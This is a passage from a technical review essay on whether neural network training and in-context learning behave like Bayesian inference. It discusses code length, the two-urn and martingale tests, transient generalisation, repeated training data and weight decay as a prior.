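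They prove a version of this for linear models. Their procedure draws starting weights from the prior and runs gradient descent to convergence on the examples so far, which gives an exact posterior sample in the settings they consider. They then record the log-probability that this sample assigns to the next example, add that example to the training set and repeat. The sum of these log-probabilities gives a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, and the gap equals the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between successive posteriors. Averaging the predictions of several samples narrows the gap. The argument extends to infinitely wide networks with a modified training procedure.

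Single-epoch training omits the crucial step of this procedure, which is to converge on the earlier examples before moving on. For ordinary networks, Lyle and colleagues offer experimental evidence instead, which they call preliminary. They trained several small convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and found a strong correlation between summed training loss and test loss. When they trained a weighted combination of the networks, SGD gave more weight to the ones that generalised better.

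The area under the loss curve also depends on where the loss starts, not only on how fast it falls. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a model can take more steps to converge than another and still have the higher marginal likelihood if it starts with better predictions.

The marginal likelihood itself can be a misleading guide to how well a trained model predicts. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi and colleagues (2022) show that widening a prior can sharply reduce the marginal likelihood while hardly changing the final predictions. Suppose the data determine 10 billion weights well, and the prior on each weight becomes ten times as wide. The code length grows by about 23 billion nats, nearly all of it from early predictions, but the posteriors under the two priors are almost identical. The *Primer* describes the debate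 as far from settled, partly because the marginal likelihood does give some guarantees about performance on new data from the same source.

A short code is good evidence that a network and its training method suit a corpus, but weaker evidence that training sampled from a posterior, because any learner that picks up the corpus's regularities quickly will produce a short code.

### How much of the cost ends up in the weights

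Several researchers use the area between the loss curve and the final loss to estimate how much information a model has learned. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats this area as the model's description length and calls a model simple if it needs few samples to learn.

In the power-law example, 28% of the total excess lies above the final loss, and the rest is what the model still fails to predict at the end. At $10^{12}$ tokens, the 28% is about 10 bits for each of 10 billion weights. At $10^{13}$ it is 51 bits per weight, more than three times what a 16-bit weight can hold. So the area above the final loss can't all be information in the final weights. Some of it is extra loss that a slow learner incurs repeatedly on the same regularity before it has learned it.

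*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the area bounds the information in the weights. Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the area also correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. But the theorem applies only to networks that nearly fit their training labels, and the bound can fail for those that underfit. On CIFAR-100, three badly underfitted networks had negative areas, which can't bound the information in their weights. The paper leaves large-scale pretraining as an open question.

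Qiu and colleagues' requential coding avoids encoding the randomness in the text. A teacher model trains on real data, while a student model generates candidate training samples. The sender selects candidates so that the accepted samples follow the teacher's distribution, and transmits only which ones to accept. Sending the choice takes about as many bits as the divergence between the two models, so it takes almost none if they agree. The receiver can then rebuild the student without the teacher or the corpus.

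For language models with 20 training tokens per weight, the code was about 1 bit per weight. The code describes the student, which only approximates a normally trained model, and it still includes anything the student learned and later forgot. Even so, it is far shorter than the prequential estimates, which suggests that most of the area under a loss curve doesn't measure information retained in the final network.

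Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach a given loss, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. This supports evhub's 2019 claim that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones, without relying on double descent or zero training error. But "simpler" here means that the receiver needs less information to reproduce the model by running a compute-intensive training process. A function could be simple in this sense without being a short program, so the result doesn't show that training favours the compact search procedures that worried evhub.

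### Learners with limited computation

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) build limits on computation into the definition of information. They consider all programs that can predict a dataset within a fixed running time, and choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the length of the data encoded with it. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that a learner with that much computation can extract. The rest of the information in the data looks random to that learner.

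They illustrate this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. Given a random row of 64 cells, a transformer had to predict the row after 48 steps. It learned the task almost at once under rule 15 and improved gradually under rule 54, but its loss never fell under rule 30. There are only 256 rules of this type, so a Bayesian who considered just those and could run each of them would need at most 8 bits to identify the right one. The transformer's code is longer for rule 30 because computing the outcome is hard, although a few rows would be enough to identify the rule. As with sparse parity, the code length depends on what the learner can compute as well as how much evidence the data contain.

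Finzi and colleagues also trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the final position first. The second format was harder to predict, so the code for the games was longer, but it had higher epiplexity, meaning that models learned more structure from it. After fine-tuning, models trained on either format solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the extra structure helped those trained on the second format judge which side was ahead.

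Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't guarantee generalisation to any particular task, because it measures the amount of structure and not its content. A code length can't predict off-distribution behaviour either, because it depends only on the probabilities a model assigned to the tokens in its corpus.

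## Bayesian inference in the context window and the strategies training selects

Bayes' rule may describe a language model better after training than during it. Even with its weights fixed, a model still learns from its context window, the text it can take into account at once. For example, given a few English words paired with their French translations, it will usually translate the next English word. Researchers call this in-context learning.

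In Bayesian inference in the context window, the hypotheses are the sources that could have written the text, not settings of the weights. The corpus supplies the prior over sources, the prompt is the data, and the weights store the rule for combining them. A network could do this inference perfectly even if SGD were nothing like a Bayesian sampler. But some researchers also use Bayes' rule to explain which inference rule training selects, and that explanation is a version of the posterior picture.

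### Why log loss rewards inference about the source

Suppose each training document comes from a source $\theta$, such as a particular writer or software project, which occurs with probability $\pi(\theta)$. The network sees the text so far, $x_{<t}$, but not the source. Given that text, the true distribution of the next token is

$$p^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\int P(x_t\mid x_{<t},\theta)\,\pi(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,d\theta,\qquad \pi(\theta\mid x_{<t})\propto\pi(\theta)\,P(x_{<t}\mid\theta)$$

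This is a posterior predictive over sources. A model's expected loss is the text's unpredictability plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution $p^*$ and the model's predictions. The network can change only the divergence, which is zero when it predicts $p^*$. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses a similar identity for squared error, in which a model's error is its distance from the Bayesian answer plus a posterior variance that no model can reduce.

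The identity describes the best possible network, not the one that training finds. It is also less informative than it looks, because any distribution over documents is a mixture of sources if each document can be its own source. Calling a network Bayesian is useful only if a compact family of sources predicts its behaviour on new prompts. Researchers can test whether a family does so when they choose the sources themselves.

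### Two urns

Suppose every document is a list of draws, with replacement, from one of two urns. Urn A's balls are 80% red, urn B's are 20% red, and the rest are blue. Each urn supplies half of the documents. Every red draw multiplies the odds on urn A by $0.8/0.2=4$, and every blue draw divides them by 4. After one red draw, urn A has a probability of 0.8, and the probability that the next draw is red is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$.

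If training had instead used a new urn for every document, with all proportions of red equally common, the best prediction after $r$ red draws out of $n$ would be $(r+1)/(n+2)$.

| Draws so far | Probability of red, two-urn prior | Probability of red, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 red | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 2 red | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 10 red | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 53 red, 47 blue | 0.80 | 0.53 |

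The two rules nearly agree at first but differ greatly on an unfamiliar urn. If the urn is half red and 53 of the first 100 draws are red, a network with the two-urn prior should put the odds on urn A at $4^6$, or 4,096 to 1, and predict red with a probability of 0.80. Its expected loss is then 1.32 bits per draw instead of 1 because its prior excludes a half-red urn, even though its inference from that prior is correct.

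### Transformers against exact answers

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers on both of these priors, using coin flips instead of urns. On coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, an exact Bayesian with the two-point prior saves 2.290 bits over 256 predictions compared with one using the uniform prior. The two transformers differed by 2.293 bits. Both figures have a standard error of 0.015.

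They also trained transformers on sequences in which each token is a pair of symbols generated by two independent random processes, with new processes in every sequence. They then tested the transformers on sequences whose token labels had been scrambled so that the symbols were no longer independent. A Bayesian predictor built on the assumption of independence can never fully adapt to this change, and theory predicts that its loss settles 2.237 bits per token above the best possible. After 1,024 tokens of one such test, the exact Bayesian predictor was 2.299 bits above the best possible loss and the transformer was 2.309 bits above it. The transformer thus matched the Bayesian predictor when it failed as well as when it succeeded, which is stronger evidence of Bayesian inference than a low loss on familiar data.

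Network size and training matter when the structure is harder to find. In another experiment, the table that assigned labels to pairs was different in every sequence, so the network had to infer it from the tokens. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor's loss was 0.038 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the source. This gap was 0.134 to 0.143 bits for two-layer transformers, which did worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. It was 0.040 bits for eight-layer transformers with more training.

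A prior can also be useful for data that don't resemble its samples. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a transformer with 300 million weights only on the output of random artificial languages, each produced by a small system of equations. On Wikipedia articles in six human languages, its loss fell from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes of context. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over these artificial languages, so the result shows flexible learning in context but not exact Bayesian inference.

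*Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) explains a departure from Bayes' rule that occurs when a prompt is longer than any in training. The paper studies transformers that process lists of counts without position information. Attention averages over the inputs, so the network's output depends on the proportions of different values in the list and not on the list's length. If the network learned exact inference on lists of 100 counts, it treats a list of 1,000 as if it contained only 100. The result is a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power 0.1. Language models encode position, so the argument doesn't apply directly to them.

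### The martingale test

For real language models, nobody knows the prior over sources. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that doesn't require knowing it. For a Bayesian, draws that are independent given some unknown source are exchangeable, meaning that, like the documents in a corpus, they have the same probability in any order. It follows that after $n$ draws the prediction for the next one equals the prediction for any later one:

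$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})$$

Under the martingale property, a model shouldn't, on average, change its prediction because of data it generated itself. After 50 coin flips, for example, it should give the 51st and 100th flips the same probability of heads. To estimate the probability for the 100th flip, the researchers had a model generate many continuations and averaged over them.

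They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models passed when tested on the next 25, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coin biases. Failures were more common when the test covered the next 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

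A further test measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about a coin's bias shrank as they saw more flips. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than under Bayes' rule, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B were closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The results do show that the models aren't reliable for filling in missing patients in a clinical trial, one of the paper's examples, but they refute only a narrower hypothesis. Any model that generates text one token at a time defines a probability for every sequence, so its forecast for a later draw always matches the average over its own continuations. It therefore fails the test only when its forecasts for the next draw and a later draw differ. A Bayesian whose prior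 included sources that drift would fail too, and such a prior is reasonable for web text, where lists often change as they go on. This prior could also explain why uncertainty shrinks slowly, though not why GPT-3.5 was overconfident.

Small errors also accumulate. If a model had a 1% chance of going off track at each draw, 22% of 25-draw continuations and 63% of 100-draw ones would go off track. Falck and colleagues therefore kept most continuations short. They also suggest that instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coin flips. The models are now several generations old.

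*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) proposes measuring such failures as extra code length instead of treating exchangeability as a yes-or-no test. A model that uses 0.001 more bits per token than an exact Bayesian uses only one extra bit over 1,000 tokens, even if it is never exactly exchangeable. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests models' reasoning for a different martingale property, which doesn't assume exchangeable data. If a model updates its stated confidence in a claim as a Bayesian would, its starting confidence shouldn't predict whether further reasoning will raise or lower that confidence.

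### Fresh batches, recurring tasks

The two-urn example gave a network its prior in advance. In practice, a network trained on a finite set of urns could learn those particular urns or a general rule for any urn. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use Bayes' rule to explain which it learns, and when.

They draw $D$ tasks from a broad distribution and keep them fixed for the whole of training. The memorising predictor is the exact Bayesian answer for someone who knows that every prompt comes from one of those $D$ tasks. The generalising predictor is the exact answer for someone who knows only the broad distribution. The paper studies three settings:

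| Setting | A task | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | An urn with fixed proportions of several colours | Averages the training urns, weighted by how well they fit the draws | Counts each colour in the prompt and adds one |
| Linear regression | A list of weights that turns inputs into a noisy output | Averages the training weights, weighted by fit | Runs ridge regression on the examples in the prompt |
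| Classification | An item with one of two labels | Recalls the label of the training item that best matches the query | Copies the label of the best match in the prompt |

Each training step generates new sequences from randomly chosen tasks, which recur throughout training. With 64 urns and a batch of 64 sequences, each urn supplies about one new sequence per step, or 100,000 over a standard run. The memorising predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on new sequences from the training tasks, so it isn't overfitting in the usual sense. Pretraining resembles this setup when many different documents rely on the same facts.

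The transformers trained on few tasks soon behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many stayed close to the generalising one. At intermediate values of $D$, they first approached the generalising predictor and later moved to the memorising one, losing accuracy on new tasks as they did. Researchers call this transient generalisation. Memorising has the lower loss, which explains the final move, but it is less obvious why a network would learn the generalising predictor first.

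### Log odds with slower evidence

Wurgaft and colleagues treat the two predictors, $M$ and $G$, as competing hypotheses. At each point in training, they predict that the transformer's output will be a weighted average of $M$ and $G$, with their posterior probabilities as weights. The log odds on memorising after $N$ training steps are

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K^\beta$$

and the weight on $M$ is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. $\Delta L$ is the average loss of $G$ minus that of $M$ on the training tasks. The prior gives a predictor of complexity $K$ a probability proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$, so $\Delta K^\beta$ is shorthand for $\log 2\,(K_M^\beta-K_G^\beta)$. The three free parameters are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

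Ordinary Bayesian log odds between two fixed predictors have a similar form, but the evidence is $N\Delta L$, where $N$ is the number of examples. Wurgaft and colleagues replace $N$ with a smaller effective number, because a network learns less from each example than an ideal Bayesian would. They assume that the network's loss at step $n$ exceeds its final level by $An^{-\alpha}$, a power law like those in measured loss curves. The excess summed over $N$ steps is then proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, as in the earlier code-length example. They divide this sum by the loss an ideal Bayesian would remove in one update, which they treat as constant, and get an effective number of $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$. If $\alpha=0.5$, ten times as many steps give about 3.2 times as much evidence.

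The last step of the derivation is doubtful. The paper uses each predictor's average loss, $L_Q$, as the constant, and this differs between $M$ and $G$. If each predictor had its own effective number, proportional to $1/L_Q$, multiplying by $L_Q$ would cancel the loss term and give both the same evidence. The formula needs a single $\gamma$ for both predictors. It is better read as an assumption, motivated by loss curves, that evidence grows as a power of $N$ than as a consequence of those curves.

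Memorising takes over when the two terms are equal:

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\Delta K^\beta}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

More tasks delay this in two ways. The memorising predictor must store a longer table, which raises $\Delta K^\beta$. It also gains less from the table, because with enough training tasks the two predictors give nearly the same answers. If the table's size is proportional to $D$ and dominates the complexity, $N^*$ grows as $D^{\beta/(1-\alpha)}$ even with $\Delta L$ fixed, and faster as $\Delta L$ shrinks. With $\alpha=0.5$, halving $\Delta L$ quadruples $N^*$.

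### How well the formula fits

The researchers tested the formula on 72 maps, each covering 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. They varied the context length, the number of colours or input dimensions, and the width of the network. On each map they fitted the three parameters to the transformer's predictions at 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $D$, and held out the rest.

The average $R^2$ between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97 for linear regression. The average rank correlation for urns was also 0.97, and in classification the formula agreed with the transformer 92% of the time. The researchers also calculated how far each transformer's predictions lay along the line from $G$ to $M$. They hadn't used this distance for fitting, and its correlation with the formula's posterior probability was 0.98 or 0.99 in every setting.

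The formula fits each map closely with only three parameters, and the researchers report that removing any of them worsens the fit. Without $\alpha$, the formula predicts memorisation much too early. But the held-out points come from the same grid as the fitted ones, so the test mostly measures interpolation. Since the outputs move smoothly from one predictor to the other, other smooth functions of $N$ and $D$ might fit too. Estimating $\alpha$ from a measured loss curve, instead of from the behaviour the formula is meant to explain, would be a harder test.

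The predicted switching times are closer to such a test. The researchers trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512 to see the switch, using a falling learning rate. The time to the switch grew more than proportionally with the number of urns, as the formula predicts, but the last two transitions came later than predicted. With a constant learning rate, some transformers stopped partway to the memorising predictor, although the formula predicts that they should reach it. A falling rate helped in some runs, but changing the length of the warmup could remove the benefit.

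The complexity measure is the weakest part of the account. No program can calculate the length of the shortest program for every predictor, so the researchers compressed Python code for each predictor, along with any stored tables, and used the smallest file size as an estimate. That size may not reflect how easily a transformer can compute the predictor. In three classification conditions, the transformers memorised small sets more readily than file sizes implied, and the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising code by five to improve the fit. The fitted $\beta$ also fell as the networks got wider, so the complexity penalty depends on the architecture as well as the predictor.

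The formula also assumes that only two strategies matter. It doesn't apply at the start of training, when a network resembles neither, so the researchers begin the comparison once some mixture of the two fits the network closely enough to meet a threshold. Other data allow more strategies, and language may allow thousands. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares four Bayesian predictors and predicts that the architecture's limits affect which ones training selects. The transformers in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments are also tiny, with 64 numbers per token and one attention head per layer.

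### A similar trade-off from singular learning theory

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, had already explained transient generalisation as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They started from the free energy and measured complexity by the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. With $n$ examples, their log odds on memorising are approximately

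$$n\,\Delta\ell-\Delta\lambda\,\log n$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the memorising solution's advantage in loss and $\Delta\lambda$ its extra complexity. Evidence keeps its full weight here, and the penalty grows slowly instead of staying fixed. Both formulas favour the simpler solution at first and the more accurate one later.

They differ in how long the switch takes. In the earlier example of two regions, where $\Delta\lambda/\Delta\ell$ was 1 million, the switch came at 16.6 million examples. A tenfold rise in that ratio would move it to 191 million, or 11.5 times as many. A tenfold rise in the ratio of $\Delta K^\beta$ to $\Delta L$ would delay Wurgaft and colleagues' switch by a factor of 100 if $\alpha=0.5$. However, Carroll and colleagues use their formula only to predict the order of events and don't fit it to training times.

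Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million weights. Those trained on 128 or fewer regression tasks ended up memorising them, while those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. Transient generalisation was clearest with 16 to 128 tasks. The estimated $\lambda$ of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression around the point where transience began, as the theory predicts. But beyond 32 tasks the estimate stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues found surprising. They suggest that the networks may have memorised the larger sets incompletely.

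The theory also implies that a transformer trained on any finite number of tasks should eventually memorise them, but above the threshold the transformers never moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues say the possible reasons include limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian inference. Wurgaft and colleagues favour too little training, because even above the threshold their transformers kept moving closer to the memorising predictor, and faster than they approached the generalising one.

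### Explanations without two competing hypotheses

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, study the same urns without fitted parameters or estimates of program length. For $D$ urns with $K$ colours, a learner has to estimate $D(K-1)$ numbers before it can memorise them all. From $N$ sequences of $T$ draws, an ideal Bayesian's expected loss per draw exceeds the memorising predictor's by about

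$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}$$

so memorising requires many more draws than there are numbers to estimate. The generalising rule is roughly a linear map from colour counts to predictions. It has about $K^2$ parameters however many urns there are, so with many urns a learner can acquire it first. Trained transformers specialised at the predicted scale and rate.

This theory concerns the amount of data, not the number of training steps. Cagnetta and Christensen trained on corpora of fixed size and took the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data, so training on a small corpus could still take many steps. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment with 256 urns and eight colours, one batch contains 8,192 draws, more than four for each of the 1,792 unknown numbers. An ideal learner would outperform the generalising predictor within about ten batches. The transformer took much longer, so the delay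 must come mainly from how slowly SGD learns, not from a shortage of evidence.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) finds transient generalisation in kernel regression, a method that only learns how to combine fixed features. The memorising solution for linear regression can be written as a polynomial in the contents of the prompt, with simple low-degree parts and complicated high-degree ones. Kernel regression learns the simple parts first, and once it has learned those up to degree three, its predictions are close to those of the generalising solution. With more data, it also learns the higher-degree parts, which pull its predictions towards the training tasks. On this account, the network's generalising solution is an unfinished version of the memorising one rather than a separate strategy.

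In this account, the higher-degree parts depend on statistics of the training tasks beyond their average and spread, which led to a new experiment with transformers. Turnbull and Simon removed those statistics while keeping the number of tasks the same, and the transformers memorised much later. They conclude that generalisation depends on how closely the training tasks resemble a bell curve, not on how many there are. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could accommodate this only if the change also affected $\Delta L$ or the compressed size of the task table.

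Kernel regression can itself be Bayesian. With a suitable ridge penalty, it gives exactly the posterior mean of a Gaussian process, the model that Mingard and colleagues used to estimate $P_B$. Turnbull and Simon's learner therefore gives every example full weight, under a prior over a vast space of functions, but it still passes through the generalising solution before reaching the memorising one. With only 16 training tasks, they plot the predicted transition out to $10^{12}$ examples. So slow memorisation alone doesn't prove that a learner discounts its evidence.

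### Whether discounted evidence is still a posterior

At any fixed $N$, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula defines a valid tempered posterior over two hypotheses. If $N$ counts examples, the likelihood is raised to the power $\gamma N^{-\alpha}$, which keeps falling as training continues. With $\alpha=0.5$, making a run four times as long halves the weight of every earlier example. Such a learner can't simply use its previous posterior as the prior for the next example, because each new example changes the weight of all the earlier ones.

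Alternatively, the $n$th example to arrive could have a fixed weight proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The total would be the same, and the learner could update one example at a time, but the order of the data would matter. With $\alpha=0.5$, the first 1% of the run would supply 10% of the evidence, and the first half 71%. This is the opposite of the forgetting that Bergsma and colleagues measured in language models, where early batches left the weakest traces.

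These experiments can't distinguish the two versions because they kept the mixture of tasks constant. Replacing the tasks halfway through a run would distinguish them. Under the first version, old and new tasks would have equal influence at the end, while under the second the old ones would have more. If the new tasks dominated, both versions would be wrong.

The sequences are independent once the urns are fixed, so a Bayesian can't justify discounting the evidence on the grounds that examples overlap, as they could with a second copy of a news report. For 256 urns with eight colours, a standard approximation puts the memorising predictor's advantage at roughly 3 nats per sequence, or about 200 nats per batch. Storing those urns in a table at 32 bits per number incurs a penalty of 65,536 bits, or about 45,000 nats. Without the discount, the evidence would overcome that penalty in about 230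 steps, but the researchers needed a run of 2 million steps to observe the switch.

Wurgaft and colleagues use rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains behaviour as optimal under given constraints. They cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given two constraints: a bias towards simplicity and slow use of evidence. The trade-off between loss and complexity seems real, since Carroll and colleagues found similar behaviour with a different measure of complexity. But the conclusion depends heavily on the constraints, which come from observations of how networks learn and whose strength is fitted to behaviour. The formula therefore summarises training well in these settings, but its fit does not show that SGD weighs hypotheses by their posterior probability.

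It also summarises behaviour on the training tasks only. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how well the transformers handled new tasks, but they didn't test whether the fitted weights predict the transformers' answers on them, which they name as a next step. The memorising and generalising predictors disagree most on new tasks, as they did about the half-red urn.

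## Repeated data and the return of Bayesian averaging

In the urn experiments, tasks recurred but every sequence was new, whereas developers of language models increasingly train on the same text more than once. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) recommended a single pass partly because every training sample is then new and comes from practically the same distribution as the test data. That advice is easy to follow only while plenty of good text remains.

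### Text grows more slowly than compute

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and the supply of web text grows 3%. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a developer who kept the ratio of tokens to weights constant would need to double the number of tokens every year. After five years, the developer would need 32 times as many tokens, while the supply of web text would have grown by 16%.

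The best text runs out first. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two Loopie models, with 20 billion and 6 billion weights. Both trained for four epochs on about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, 2.28 trillion tokens in all, before a second stage on other data. The group repeated the text because, in its earlier experience, repeating good text could work better than one pass over a larger, lower-quality corpus.

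Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, set the number of epochs separately for each source when training Soofi S, a model with 31.6 billion weights, on about 27 trillion tokens. They planned two to six epochs in the first phase for the best web text and for synthetic web text, and left out medium-quality web text. They planned four epochs for mathematical web pages and 8.4 for a scarce set of high-quality German web pages. The phase ended after about 20 trillion of the planned 23 trillion tokens, so the true counts are probably about 13% lower. In the second phase, they typically cut repeated sources to one epoch or replaced them with newer text.

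### What a repeated token is worth

A second epoch would be worth nothing to an ideal Bayesian. To find out what one is worth to a network, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated training with single passes over fresh text. Suppose a model trains for $R$ epochs on $U$ unique tokens, which makes $D=RU$ tokens in total. Let $U_{\text{eq}}$ be the amount of fresh text that would give the same model the same held-out loss in one epoch. The value of a repeated token is

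$$\eta=\frac{U_{\text{eq}}-U}{D-U}$$

The ratio $\eta$ is 1 if repeated tokens are as useful as fresh ones and 0 if they are useless. A model with 59 million weights, trained on a billion tokens four times, did as well as if it had been trained once on about 3.43 billion fresh tokens. The 3 billion repeated tokens were equivalent to about 2.43 billion fresh ones, so $\eta$ was 0.81. For a model with a billion weights trained on the same text, $\eta$ was 0.59.

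The main experiment used web text and models with 23 to 361 million weights. Training lasted 1 to 16 epochs and covered 5 to 300 tokens per weight, counting repeats. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. With 300 tokens per weight, the value fell to about 0.65 after eight epochs, and with five tokens per weight it fell to zero or below. These values are averages over all the repeats, so the last epoch was worth less than the average. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single-epoch run on the same amount of text ended with a higher loss than that run.

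This is further evidence that one pass falls well short of conditioning on the data. A network that had extracted all the information in its training text would gain nothing from a second pass, but a second pass helps almost as much as new text. After many epochs, training instead gives the data too much weight. A Bayesian who mistook $R$ copies of the data for independent evidence would raise the likelihood to the power $R$ and become overconfident, which is roughly what happens to an overfitted network.

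Chai and Xiong also measured the cost of repetition against an equally long run on fresh text. In bits per byte, it was about

$$\Delta L=0.0203\,z^{1.07},\qquad z=\frac{(R-1)N}{U}$$

where $N$ is the total number of weights. For the larger Loopie model, $z$ is $3\times20/570$, or about 0.1, and the formula gives a cost of 0.0018 bits per byte, slightly less than the experiment could resolve. That is a long extrapolation to a different architecture, but it suggests that four epochs were a safe choice.

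The best number of epochs depends on how much text there is per weight. With a billion unique tokens, a model with 127 million weights reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, while one with 2 billion reached it after fewer than four. The spacing of repeats also matters, since reading each part of the corpus several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, although a Bayesian would have the same evidence either way.

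Two studies disagree about which kinds of text tolerate repetition. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, repeated specialised text within a larger supply of fresh web text, with more than 100 training tokens per weight. Domains with lower loss, meaning more predictable text, benefited from more repetition. Mathematics did best at about five repetitions, close to the 5.28 passes in MAI-Base-1's training, while code, Wikipedia and medical text did best at fewer. Chai and Xiong found that repetition became harmful sooner for more predictable sources, with code the worst. They trained a small model on 200 million tokens from one source at a time, without any fresh text, which may explain the disagreement.

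None of Chai and Xiong's runs used weight decay, and they expect the numbers to change with it.

### Weight decay at thirty times the usual strength

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go when text is limited but compute isn't. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text and began with standard practice, which uses a weight decay of 0.1. Adding epochs eventually raised the loss, and so did adding weights, even when they chose the best number of epochs for each model size.

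They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the model with 150 million weights, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. They also trained ensembles, which average the predictions of models trained with different random seeds.

| Method, with 200 million unique tokens | Loss (nats per token) | How obtained |
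|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay, best size and number of epochs | 3.75 | Trained |
| Tuned weight decay, one model with 300 million weights | 3.57 | Trained |
| Tuned weight decay, one infinitely large model | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Ensemble of eight models with 300 million weights each | 3.32 | Trained |
| Infinitely many models with 300 million weights each | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

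The group estimates that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. That figure depends on one extrapolation to infinitely many models and another to infinitely large ones. The standard method would need 3.75 times as much text to match the best ensemble the group actually trained, which had five models with 1.4 billion weights each, and 2.09 times as much to match the best single model.

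Later work supports the result for weight decay. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), stronger decay and retuned training cut the loss from 3.88 to 3.42 for models trained on 100 million unique tokens. These changes also removed the apparent advantage that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked text, had on scarce data.

### Weight decay as a prior

If weight decay represents a Gaussian prior, its strength should be inversely proportional to the prior's variance and to the number of unique tokens. It shouldn't depend on how many times the optimiser goes over the data, because repetition adds no new evidence.

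Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, provide the numbers to check this. They searched for the best settings at 110 combinations of text, model size and epochs, and fitted the best weight decay as

$$\lambda^*\approx108\;U^{-0.87}\,N^{0.40}\,R^{0.66}$$

The exponent on $U$ is close to the −1 that a fixed prior predicts. The exponent on $N$ is also compatible with a prior, but not one that gives weights the same variance in every network. Programmers commonly draw starting weights with a variance inversely proportional to the network's width, and width typically grows between the cube root and the square root of $N$. Under a prior with that variance, decay would grow as $N$ to a power between 0.33 and 0.5.

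The exponent on $R$ doesn't fit the Bayesian picture. Going from 2 epochs to 16 multiplies the best weight decay by almost four, although the text is unchanged. The implied prior therefore depends on how long training lasts, as does the prior that would match gradient flow.

Such strong weight decay also speeds up forgetting, whereas a prior over weights does not discount old evidence. Kim and colleagues' batches contained about 262,000 tokens, so an epoch was roughly 800 steps. At their peak learning rate of 0.001, a decay setting of 3.2 shrinks the weights by 0.32% per step. After one epoch at that rate, only 8% of an earlier update would be left, compared with 92% at the standard setting of 0.1. The model has to keep relearning from each new pass, which favors regularities that many documents share over details of a single document.

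AdamW rescales the gradient of the loss but not the weight decay, so training doesn't generally settle where the penalised loss is lowest. Even if it did, it would produce one setting of the weights, not a posterior average.

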